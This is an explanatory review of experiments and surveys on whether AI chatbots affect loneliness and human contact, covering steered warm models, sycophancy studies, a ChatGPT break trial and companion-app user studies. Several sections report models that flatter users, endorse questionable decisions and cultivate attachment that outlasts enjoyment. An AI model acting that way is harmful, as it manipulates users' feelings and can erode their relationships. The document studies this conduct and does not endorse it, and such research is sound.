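Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers set β, which controls how far the steered model may depart from the original, at 0.1. Training randomly either adds the vector (d = +1) or subtracts it (d = −1). A vector that does nothing has S − A = 0 and a loss of 0.693. If adding the vector doubles the probability of the seeking reply and halves that of the avoiding one, S − A is 1.39 and the loss falls to about 0.626. When d is −1, the loss falls below 0.693 only if S − A is negative, so the same vector has to favor the seeking reply when added and the avoiding reply when subtracted.

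The dose comes last. Before adding the vector, the researchers multiply it by a number, λ:

new activations = old activations + λ × vector

With λ at 0, the model behaves as it normally does. Adding one full copy of the vector (λ = +1) makes it most relationship-seeking, while subtracting one (λ = −1) makes it cold and formal. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. Stronger doses made the model noticeably worse at standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so participants might then have been reacting to a less capable chatbot rather than a friendlier one.

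The team trained 32 such vectors and chose one that acts on the 31st layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose internal workings anyone can modify. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of how sociable, warm and human-like the model seemed rose linearly with λ, while its replies stayed about as coherent. When simulated users asked the steered model to change its manner, its score moved by less than a quarter of a point.

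The vector that made the model more relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose steadily with λ, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. Participants with a more relationship-seeking model therefore also had a more sycophantic one, so the trial can't separate any effects of the two traits.

### Four weeks of warmer and colder models

In the main trial, 1,996 UK adults had at least one conversation with a model at one of the five doses, and about nine in ten stayed to the end. They talked for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned half to emotional and personal topics and half to debates about UK policy, and gave half a model that remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, another 1,506 people had a single session and came back a month later.

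The researchers organised the results around a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure someone takes in an experience, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker, for example, can stop enjoying cigarettes and still crave them.

Participants rated how much they liked the model after each conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings of the relationship-seeking models gradually fell and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose. Participants never found the relationship-seeking models more helpful, with a difference of 0.2 points over the month. They felt about 2.5 points better after talking to a relationship-seeking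 model than to a relationship-avoiding one, but the lift from the relationship-seeking models also shrank over the sessions.

The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking models. It rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, and faster at higher doses, even though people were enjoying the relationship-seeking models less.

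Most of that rise came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good and not just for the weekend. The same statement then described a bigger loss, so some of the increase may reflect the end of the trial rather than four weeks of growing attachment. This does not explain why the rise was steeper with the warmer models, because all users faced the same ending, but the difference was small (0.6 points a week for each unit of λ) and only just significant.

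Other measures showed similar effects. At the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking models rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than the others did, after adjusting for their answers at the start. A single session had no such effect a month later. Users of the relationship-seeking models also felt better understood, by 10 points, but this feeling declined over the four weeks, and faster at higher doses. Kirk and colleagues consider this decline the worrying part. In human friendships, the thrill also wears off, but the sense of being understood normally deepens at the same time.

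The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. After the last task, participants could finish at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the long or the short study. The goodbyes are hard to interpret as a sign of attachment because many users of the coldest model also said goodbye, and the warm and cold models did not differ significantly on average. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

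Engagement, attachment, the tendency to see the model as a friend and the wish for future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth (λ = +0.5) and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A model that talks about its childhood may put people off. The moderate dose is the more realistic one, as the team places typical models released in 2025 at about λ = 0.3, and a product can have most of the effect without telling users it loves them.

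In the trial, people who discussed emotional topics scored higher for reliance on the model than those who debated policy, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. The score combined two questions, one about wanting to take problems to the AI between sessions and one about using its information or acting on its advice. Neither question covered whether people would otherwise have gone to someone else for help.

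None of this measurably changed people's social health over the four weeks. Participants completed four standard questionnaires before and after the trial, and the researchers combined most of the answers about loneliness and social connectedness into a single score. Relationship-seeking models raised this score by 0.04 standard deviations compared with relationship-avoiding ones (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). The data are therefore consistent with anything from a tiny harm to a small benefit.

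This null result is much more informative than those of the smaller trials, which could have missed an effect several times that size. But it only compares warm models with cold ones. The score also combines how people feel with how many people they could turn to, so it could hide a fall in contact with friends if the chatbot also made people feel less lonely.

Emotional health, a second score covering depression, anxiety and general well-being, did not depend on the model's warmth either. It was slightly worse (by 0.06 SD) among people who had spent the month discussing emotional topics than among those who had debated policy. When Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one session, the emotional-topics group was no worse off, while the policy group had improved. They therefore suspect that people who discussed emotional topics missed a benefit rather than being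 directly harmed, though this comparison was not randomised.

### What "one in 23" means

Averages can hide people who react strongly, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each participant changed over the month. They sorted participants into four profiles, based on whether liking (ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was) and wanting (separation distress) each went up or down.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
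|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting did not rise | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers treat the top right-hand cell, where people wanted the model more while liking it less, as a sign of dependency forming. They report that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person fitted this profile. Epidemiologists call this the number needed to harm, and it corresponds to a risk difference of 4.3 percentage points (1/23). Since 23% of all participants fitted the profile, the share was probably about 21% with the relationship-avoiding models and 25% with the relationship-seeking ones.

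The number needed to harm of 23 means that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot, one more showed this pattern of dependence than would have with a cold, formal one. Roughly a fifth of the people with the cold chatbot showed it too, so about five of the 23 would have shown it anyway. For people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional conversations, which is closer to how people use companion apps, the number needed to harm was 11.

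The profile is also far from a diagnosis. It rests on whether a few ratings rose or fell, including one statement about sadness that participants rated four times, so someone whose sadness rose slightly while her enthusiasm slipped would be grouped with someone in real distress. The evidence for the figure of 23 is fairly weak (p = 0.025). The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and a two-sided test would have put the result right at the usual threshold of 0.05. The figure of 11 has stronger support (p = 0.002).

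### Models that agree with the user

A third set of experiments examined the model's agreement with its user, which Kirk and colleagues could not isolate. Between January and April 2026, researchers ran five studies with 3,075 US adults, all using a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Participants asked for advice on their own problems.

The researchers compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one. An unmodified model already tends to agree with users, so to create a neutral baseline, they had the model write a normal reply and then used a second pass to remove any language that validated or affirmed the user. For some of the studies, they also created a challenging model by inserting a hidden earlier exchange in which the user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions in his reasoning. Any difference between the sycophantic and neutral models should come from active affirmation, whereas a difference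 between the sycophantic and challenging models could come from the criticism instead.

In the first two studies, participants associated emotional support and support for their self-esteem mainly with people close to them. A single conversation with the sycophantic model, which agreed with them, also provided both kinds of support.

The third study tested how talking to a sycophantic model affects people's attitudes toward discussing the same problem with a person. Each of the 592 participants described a problem and named someone they would normally take it to. They discussed it with either the sycophantic or the neutral model, then said how they expected a conversation with that person to go. Those who had used the sycophantic model expected that being understood would take more effort (0.18 SD) and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26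 SD). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the sycophantic group expected more effort than about 57% of the neutral group, and felt more strongly than about 60% of it that they had talked enough.

Both effects are small, but they come from a single conversation, and they suggest how chatbots might begin to displace seeking help from other people. Someone who feels she has already gone over a problem once, and who expects a friend to need more explaining than the chatbot did, has less reason to ring the friend. The study measured only expectations, so it doesn't show whether she would actually skip the call.

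The fourth study looked for effects over time by assigning 1,364 people to the sycophantic model, the neutral model, the challenging model or no AI. Those with a model had four conversations a week for three weeks, each on a topic they picked from a list of 16. The researchers built the list around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or going without sleep, because uncritical agreement could do the most damage there. The effects may well be weaker in typical chatbot use, where many questions don't involve a bad decision that the chatbot could endorse.

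By the end of the trial, people with the sycophantic model were nearly as likely to want personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral model. The time they spent with other people did not change. This is the first experimental result to fit Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that chatbots might make people less content with their relationships without changing how much time they spend with others.

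This result deserves some caution because the difference is 0.19 points and satisfaction was a secondary outcome. The main outcomes were feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, the tendency to think oneself better than others, and the preference for AI advice over human advice. When researchers measure many things, a few will differ by chance. The gap between the two chatbots could also come from one lowering satisfaction or from the other raising it.

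The sycophantic model did no more for people's emotional well-being than the neutral or the challenging model, so there was no extra improvement in mood to offset any loss of satisfaction. Its advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of other people than the other two models' advice. People who act on such advice may end up with worse relationships, so the model could lower satisfaction this way as well as by raising their standards. The group without AI filled in only the first and last surveys, so its week-by-week changes can't be compared with those of the other groups. It also had no regular task, so differences between it and the chatbot groups could partly reflect the effect of thinking about one's doubtful decisions for twelve sessions, whatever the chatbot replied.

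Under the compensation hypothesis, sycophancy should affect people with few social ties differently from others. The researchers found that the size of the main effects did not depend on the strength of participants' social networks, how agreeable they were, or how much they had trusted AI advice beforehand. This suggests that sycophancy affects isolated users about as much as ordinary ones.

In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three models, without being told which was which, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic model was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. The order of the conversations made no difference. Those who picked the sycophantic model tended to say that it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their model gave the most useful advice, and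 those who picked the challenging model were more likely to describe theirs as objective. People seem to have known, at least in part, what they were choosing, and to have chosen the sycophantic model because it made them feel understood. But Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood by their warm models as the weeks went by, so a preference formed over three turns of conversation may be a poor guide to what someone will value after a month.

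### Attitudes moved and contact did not

A few weeks with a warmer or more agreeable model made people sadder to lose the chatbot, more inclined to seek its company or advice again, and slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Their measured contact with other people did not change. In Fang and colleagues' trial, socialising did not depend on the assigned mode or topic. The social health score hardly differed between warm and cold models, and time with others stayed steady through three weeks of sycophantic advice.

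Attitudes may change before contact does, in which case trials of three or four weeks end too early to detect a change in contact. The French trial makes this explanation less convincing, since people there were eating more dinners alone after only four weeks. But if people stay home because they are having the conversations at all, and how the chatbot behaves matters little, then contact would fall in the French trial and would not differ between one chatbot and another.

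## A trial that takes AI assistants away

Researchers can also test whether using AI at all reduces contact with people by taking it away from existing users. Zhao and colleagues did this in a deactivation experiment that ran from May to July 2026, roughly the reverse of the French trial that added a daily AI conversation. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), lead author Dora Zhao explained that her team chose this design because they wanted to know the effects of sustained use, whereas many earlier experiments had asked people to start using AI.

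### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 625 Americans through Prolific. All of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had done so for at least a month, and had agreed to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them. Only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of participants had never used AI for social purposes. The trial therefore mainly tests instrumental use, meaning use to get a task done or a question answered rather than for company.

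Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to go without them for one day. Everyone installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI websites. Participants could still use ChatGPT on their phones, so the extension also checked the list of recent conversations in their ChatGPT accounts, which covers all devices. It could not detect Gemini use on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report those lapses themselves. Among those who finished the trial, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their assignment.

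The control group took a one-day break so that participants would be less likely to guess what the researchers expected and adjust their answers to match. The break was also meant to prevent uneven dropout. If only one group had to give up AI, people who dislike being cut off might leave that group, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. One day is short enough that the trial still comes close to comparing two weeks without AI with normal use.

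Participants completed long surveys roughly a week before the break, halfway through it and at the end. They completed shorter surveys in between and two weeks after the break ended. On eleven other days they reported their mood, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had spent socialising and working. Daily questions rely less on memory than questions about a typical week.

### Less loneliness, more contact

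Each effect below is the difference between the two groups' changes, except in the last row, which compares their loneliness at follow-up, adjusted for their loneliness at the start.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social interactions per day (daily surveys) | +0.15 | Yes |
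| Time spent socialising (daily surveys) | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working (daily surveys) | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |

Mood and general well-being did not change significantly. The effect on loneliness is small.

The paper's abstract lists time spent socialising among the significant increases, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). There is clearer evidence that the gap between the groups widened, by 0.024 SD a day, or about a third of an SD over two weeks. The gap in the number of interactions also widened. If people had socialised more only because the break from AI was new, the gap would probably have narrowed.

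People who lost their AI assistant socialised more, and an increase in their working time of much over 0.1 SD is unlikely. If AI frees people to see their friends, losing it should have made them work longer and socialise less. The survey measured working time but not output, so they may have got less done in those hours.

People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, while daily hours of AI use made no difference. This counts against the simplest displacement theory, in which heavy users lose the most time with others. The result fits better with the idea that people gradually take more of their small requests to AI, although early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways. The harm shows no sign of wearing off with experience, unlike the harm in the Pittsburgh internet study, which faded after a year or so.

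The lower loneliness at the follow-up is harder to interpret, since participants were free to use AI again. Those from the two-week group reported using it less than the control group did (−0.43 SD). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. Some people may have kept up the habit of asking others for help. The mismatch between reported and recorded use could also mean that participants tended to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effect was larger at the follow-up than during the break, but this doesn't show that the benefit grew, because fewer people answered the follow-up and the researchers used a different statistical model for it.

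### Small questions and favours

Zhao and colleagues attribute the result partly to AI assistants replacing the everyday favours and questions people would otherwise ask of each other. They cite earlier studies in which even minimal exchanges with other people improved mood and feelings of belonging.

At the end of the break, the two-week group described in their own words how their social interactions had changed. About 42% of the responses described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a change that was mixed or for the worse. In 7.7% of responses, people said they had turned to others for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. In 18.8%, they said they had sought more interaction in general. Others mentioned more free time or fewer distractions (9.2%), or being more present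 in conversations (8.5%).

The 7.7% is about 20 people, too few to explain the result alone. For the group's average loneliness to fall by 0.10 SD, each of them would have had to become about 1.3 SD less lonely, or 13 points on a scale with an SD of 10. Either many more people asked others for help without mentioning it, or the break also reduced loneliness in other ways, such as by cutting screen time.

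In a mediation analysis they describe as exploratory, the researchers estimated that time spent socialising after the first week accounted for part of the fall in loneliness (−0.025 SD) and satisfaction with social interactions for another part (−0.054 SD). They could not randomly assign either variable, so people who were already becoming less lonely may have gone out more and enjoyed it more.

Evidence from workplaces and universities supports the idea that AI replaces small requests. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, asked 248 office workers to imagine completing ten tasks, most of them with AI, and to rate how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help afterwards. Using AI lowered their ratings by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points), but small and not significant for looking up facts, which people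 were least inclined to ask colleagues about anyway. The ratings measure intentions in imagined situations, and people may behave differently when stuck on a real problem.

Some staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have described the same change in their own work. Anthropic reports that staff now turn first to Claude with questions they used to ask colleagues, and one employee said that junior people came to them less often. One of the company's engineering leaders has said that some employees felt lonely using its coding tool because they interacted less with coworkers (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*).

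People who don't use AI can be affected too. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing students in North America. Thirteen of them said that requests for help between peers now often went through AI. One student who had never used it found that her friends answered her questions with code from ChatGPT. Another said that if you admit to struggling, someone will probably tell you to ask ChatGPT.

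These interviews come from a small group in one subject, but they suggest that AI could affect a whole community more than it affects one person who gives it up, a difference that Zhao and colleagues' trial could not measure. A woman who loses access to AI may go back to calling her mother for recipes, but she may still miss out on calls from friends who use AI.

### Questions that people used to ask strangers

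On Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, programmers answer each other's questions for free. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) estimated that by March 2023 daily visits to the site were about 12% lower than traffic to other large websites would have predicted. The number of questions also fell, and newer users were the most likely to leave. Reddit's communities for programmers showed no decline, which Burtch and colleagues attributed to stronger social bonds there.

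Stack Overflow has since lost almost all its new questions. PPC Land (2026) reports that the annual total fell from 1.34 million in 2022 to 109,000 in 2025, and that July 2026 brought only 1,442. The decline began before ChatGPT but then accelerated, from about 8% a year between 2016 and 2022 to 41%, 49% and 73% in the next three years. The site's unfriendly moderation, which many people blame, was well known long before the steep fall. The early losses were concentrated in routine questions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, posts on existing topics fell by 13.4%, and after seven months novel questions made up a record 41% of posts.

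Reddit is the main counterexample. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities where people ask for practical advice, on topics such as law, money and computer trouble, with 90 hobby communities over the same months. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts had not increased enough to hide a substantial decline in posts written by people. Over a longer period that included 2024 and 2025, posts rose by 24%, but changes at Google may have sent more people to Reddit in those years.

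Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT was released. Communities for idle curiosity, such as those that explain things in simple terms, lost 18% of their posts after the release, but they had already been shrinking at the same rate for years. The researchers argue that similar existing declines could account for earlier estimates, including the 25% fall on Stack Overflow that del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) attributed to ChatGPT in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. However, a decline at the old rate can't explain what happened to Stack Overflow afterwards.

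So programmers have very probably taken their questions to AI, but people with legal or money problems had not clearly stopped asking strangers on Reddit. Some may want to hear from someone who has had the same problem. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users said they went to AI for convenience but still took complex questions, and those where trust mattered, to online communities. The researchers recruited many of these 217 people through such communities, so people who had left for good were probably underrepresented. Losing an exchange with a stranger on Stack Overflow also matters less to most people's relationships than losing a call to a parent.

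### How well the result holds up

The trial's main result is fairly fragile. Dolan points out that the researchers planned for an effect of at least 0.30 SD, three times what they found. Their registered plan was also to compare the first and last surveys, but they used all five surveys taken up to the end of the break. They report that an analysis closer to the plan gave estimates of similar size and direction. But the main result for loneliness has a p-value of 0.028, so a slightly less precise analysis could easily miss the usual threshold of 0.05.

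Dropout is a more serious problem. In the control group, 25.7% left before the end of the break period, compared with 14.1% in the two-week group. Money probably contributed, because people could earn an $80 bonus for completing the two-week break but only $5.71 for the one-day break. The people who stayed may therefore have differed between the groups, even though assignment was random. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured but could not adjust for others. The effect would disappear if loneliness had fallen by roughly 0.4 SD more among the control participants who left than among those who stayed, assuming that dropout in the two-week group made no difference. A gap that large is possible but would be surprising.

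The bonus may also have affected answers. People who had earned $80 for giving up AI had reason to see the two weeks as worthwhile and not to admit to using Gemini on their phones. If general satisfaction had skewed their answers, their reported mood should have improved too, and it didn't. Still, participants reported every social outcome themselves, and they knew whether they had gone without AI for a day or for two weeks.

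Everyone in the trial was willing to stop using AI assistants for $40 a week. People who rely on AI to do their jobs, or who can't bear to be without a chatbot's company, would probably have refused, so the trial can't show how a break would affect them.

Taking away a habit also doesn't simply reverse the effects of acquiring it. Suppose a man asks his brother which laptop to buy because the extension has blocked ChatGPT. Before he had ChatGPT, he may have read reviews online instead of asking his brother, in which case the break created a conversation rather than restoring one that AI had displaced. The break also lasted only two weeks, and his brother might become less patient if the questions continued. The French trial makes the result more believable, because adding AI conversations there raised loneliness and reduced contact. However, those conversations were personal, and most of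 the ChatGPT use in Zhao and colleagues' trial was not.

### How it compares with giving up social media

Zhao and colleagues based their design on experiments that paid people to stop using social media. They modelled the control group's short break on Hunt Allcott and colleagues' study of Facebook and Instagram, and took their mood measure from the same group's earlier study of Facebook. They report that in such studies, giving up social media can increase offline social activity and improve well-being. Their own participants also saw more of other people, but their mood and general well-being did not improve.

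Someone who leaves Facebook gives up messages and news from friends as well as scrolling, so any gain in offline contact comes with some loss of online contact, whereas someone who stops using ChatGPT loses no contact with anyone. A break from AI could therefore do more for a person's social life for each hour of use given up, even if it does less for their mood.

Both kinds of break also take people away from a screen, and some of Zhao and colleagues' participants said this was why their social lives improved. A comparison group that gave up another website it used just as much, such as a news or shopping site, would show how much of the benefit came from losing the assistant itself.

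## Surveys and studies that follow users over months

None of the trials described so far lasted longer than four weeks. Surveys can reach people who chose a chatbot for themselves and have used it for a year or more, but it is hard to tell cause from effect in their results. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new city, may lead to both loneliness and chatbot use.

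In November 2026, the polling company Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*), and this group reported more loneliness than the rest. The researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. The large sample makes the size of the association more certain, but it can't show the direction because each person reported loneliness and chatbot use at the same time.

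### How repeated surveys try to separate cause from effect

Researchers can learn more from a panel study, which surveys the same people several times. For example, four people might rate their loneliness from 1 to 7 and report how many evenings a week they talk to a chatbot, in January and again in May.

| | Loneliness in January | Chatbot evenings in January | Loneliness in May | Chatbot evenings in May |
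|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Beth | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Carl | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Dan | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Anna and Beth were equally lonely in January, but Anna used the chatbot more, and by May she was lonelier than Beth. This suggests that chatbot use increases loneliness. Carl and Dan used the chatbot equally in January, but Carl was lonelier, and by May he was using it more than Dan. This suggests that loneliness increases chatbot use. Both can be true at once, and with hundreds of people researchers can estimate both effects from a pair of equations:

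loneliness in May = a + b × loneliness in January + c × use in January

use in May = d + e × use in January + f × loneliness in January

Here c is the extra loneliness in May that goes with each extra chatbot evening in January, among people who were equally lonely in January. Anna and Beth differed by five evenings in January and by one point of loneliness in May, so c is 0.2 for them. Similarly, f is 0.75 evenings per point of loneliness for Carl and Dan.

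The method goes wrong if Anna and Beth weren't really equally lonely. Anna may usually score 5 but have filled in the January survey during a good week. By May she is back to normal, and the equation counts the change as an effect of the chatbot. With three or more surveys, researchers can instead compare Anna with her own average, checking whether she is lonelier than usual in the survey after one in which she used the chatbot more than usual. This removes the influence of anything about her that stays the same, such as shyness, but not of events, such as a bereavement in February.

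The time between surveys also affects what a study can detect. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) followed 753 Finnish adults through six surveys and compared each person with their own usual levels of both. When people's internet use was more problematic than usual, they were also lonelier in the same survey, and vice versa. But neither predicted the other in surveys six or twelve months later. Surveys held months apart could also miss a chatbot's effect on loneliness if it appears within days and then fades.

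### A year in four countries

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents said they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as regular conversation and company.

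Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. In one question, they asked people how emotionally isolated they had felt from others. Those who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected tended to use chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

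The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is firmer than the evidence for the reverse, because it appears on both measures. The single question may still have picked up a real change that the broader measure missed. Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable, and a person may come to feel cut off while their friendships stay much the same.

Measurement error could also produce this pattern. A single question measures loneliness only roughly, so two people who give the same answer may differ a good deal in how lonely they are. If lonely people are drawn to chatbots, the heavier user of the two is probably the lonelier one, and she will tend to report more loneliness later, as in Anna's case. A harmful effect would then appear with the single question, but little or none would appear with a more reliable measure. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise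 against strong conclusions.

They also asked about major life events, which can create a false link between chatbot use and loneliness only if they affect both. Hedrih reports that people felt less connected after a break-up but did not use chatbots more, and that no other major event was followed by more chatbot use either. Smaller changes, such as a close friend gradually losing touch, could still create such a link.

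### Two studies of Character.AI users

Folk and Dunn's participants were ordinary adults, and most did not use chatbots socially. In two studies, a team at Stanford and other universities studied users of Character.AI, where people talk to characters that they or others have created.

*The Rise of AI Companions*, which has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, surveyed 1,131 American users once. Six questions about well-being asked users about their life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than people who used them mainly for other reasons, such as entertainment (a coefficient of −0.48). This difference was about as large as the one between people whose circles of close friends and relatives differed in size by one standard deviation.

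Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, but 51% described their relationship with it in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers therefore also measured companionship from these descriptions and from conversations that 237 people donated. Well-being was lower among companionship users on both measures (−0.32 and −0.27), so the association doesn't depend on how people label their own motives.

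The researchers also report that the association was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively and among those who told the chatbots more about themselves. These two findings are weaker because they rely on the question about main reasons, which identified only about 130 companionship users, and neither was significant when the researchers used people's own descriptions instead.

The content of the conversations also suggests that low well-being may have led to the chatbot use. Of the conversations in which people disclosed a great deal, 61% concerned emotional distress and 18% concerned suicidal thoughts. Many of these people were probably distressed before they started chatting. Diyi Yang, who led the research, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging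 with AI", but a survey taken once can't show that chatbot use made them lonelier.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users between September 2024 and September 2025, and 439 of them answered a second survey about twelve months after their first. A quarter of those 439 had stopped using the chatbots. The clearest results were that people who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be using them a year later, and that they later used them more for companionship and confided in them more. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbot in companionship terms rose from 173 to 217. People who start using a chatbot character for fun may therefore end up using it for company.

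The results for well-being are less clear. Chatbot use at the start had no direct association with well-being a year later, after the researchers controlled for initial well-being and later chatbot use. The association was indirect, in that heavy early users tended to be heavy later users, and heavy later users had slightly lower well-being. The data on later use and well-being come from the same survey, so the direction of that link is as uncertain as in Gallup's.

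The same problem affects the paper's main claim about displacement. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues conclude that chatbots may lower well-being by displacing human contact. But they did not ask about in-person contact in the first survey, so they can't tell whether it fell after people took up chatbots or had been low all along. The question also counted time with colleagues and classmates, so someone who lost his job would have less in-person contact and more time for Character.AI, even if the chatbot had not displaced any of that contact.

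The abstract contains a stronger claim, that lower in-person contact mainly explained the link between chatbot use and well-being, but the paper's estimates don't support "mainly". For intensity of use, the part of the link that ran through in-person contact was −0.02 and the rest was −0.06, so on these figures contact accounts for about a quarter of the link. The −0.06 estimate fell just short of statistical significance, but that doesn't mean it is zero.

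To check timing, the researchers simulated each person's chatbot use at points between the two surveys by blending the two answers. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier answer. This would be expected if people turn to chatbots when they are already unhappy, but it would also fit an effect of chatbots that wears off within months.

Finally, almost two thirds of the original participants did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left Prolific, where the team had recruited them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start, had used AI less intensively, and were more often single. The researchers applied a statistical correction, but it can only adjust for differences they had measured. Average scores for life satisfaction and belonging were also clearly lower in the second survey, but this isn't evidence of a decline,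 because the first averages include everyone who later dropped out.

Randomized experiments strengthen these two studies' case that chatbots displace contact with other people, because contact fell when researchers added AI conversations and rose when they took assistants away. The Character.AI studies also found that companionship use often lasts and deepens over a year, which no trial has been long enough to show.

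### Replika users before and after they joined

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts rather than questionnaires. They found people who mentioned "my Replika" in a forum for the app's users, and collected everything these people had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of them with people who, before a comparable date, had posted in similar ways and shown similar signs of distress. One comparison group posted about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, another about voice assistants such as Alexa, and a third about films or cute animals.

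The researchers used difference-in-differences. If the share of lonely posts rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% in a comparison group, the estimated effect of Replika would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 percentage points. The subtraction removes fixed differences between the groups and anything that affected both equally, such as a year of bad news.

The team trained software to identify lonely posts using a forum where people discuss loneliness, and did the same for depression and suicidal thoughts. All three kinds of post increased among Replika users relative to every comparison group, by an estimated 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points for loneliness, 1.3 to 1.8 for depression and 0.6 to 1.4 for suicidal thoughts. Replika users also replied to other people's posts slightly less compared with the two groups that used other AI products, but not compared with the film and animal fans.

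The paper's list of average changes suggests that the increase in loneliness is relative to the comparison groups, where lonely language fell by between 30% and 47% while hardly changing among Replika users. The matching may explain this. To find film fans who sounded as lonely as future Replika users, the researchers would have tended to pick people who were having an unusually bad year, and such people usually recover. Replika users may have had longer-lasting troubles, which could be why they downloaded the app. The gap would then appear even if Replika had no effect. This explanation works less well for suicidal language, which rose by about 12% among Replika users.

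Other problems remain. People often try a companion app after a death or a separation, which matching on old posts can't predict. The second-year posts also include those in the Replika forums, where loneliness is a natural subject. And in February 2023, early in the sampled period, Replika abruptly removed its erotic role-play, which upset many users. In *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT, the researchers stress that their findings don't settle whether relying on AI for emotional support is good or bad.

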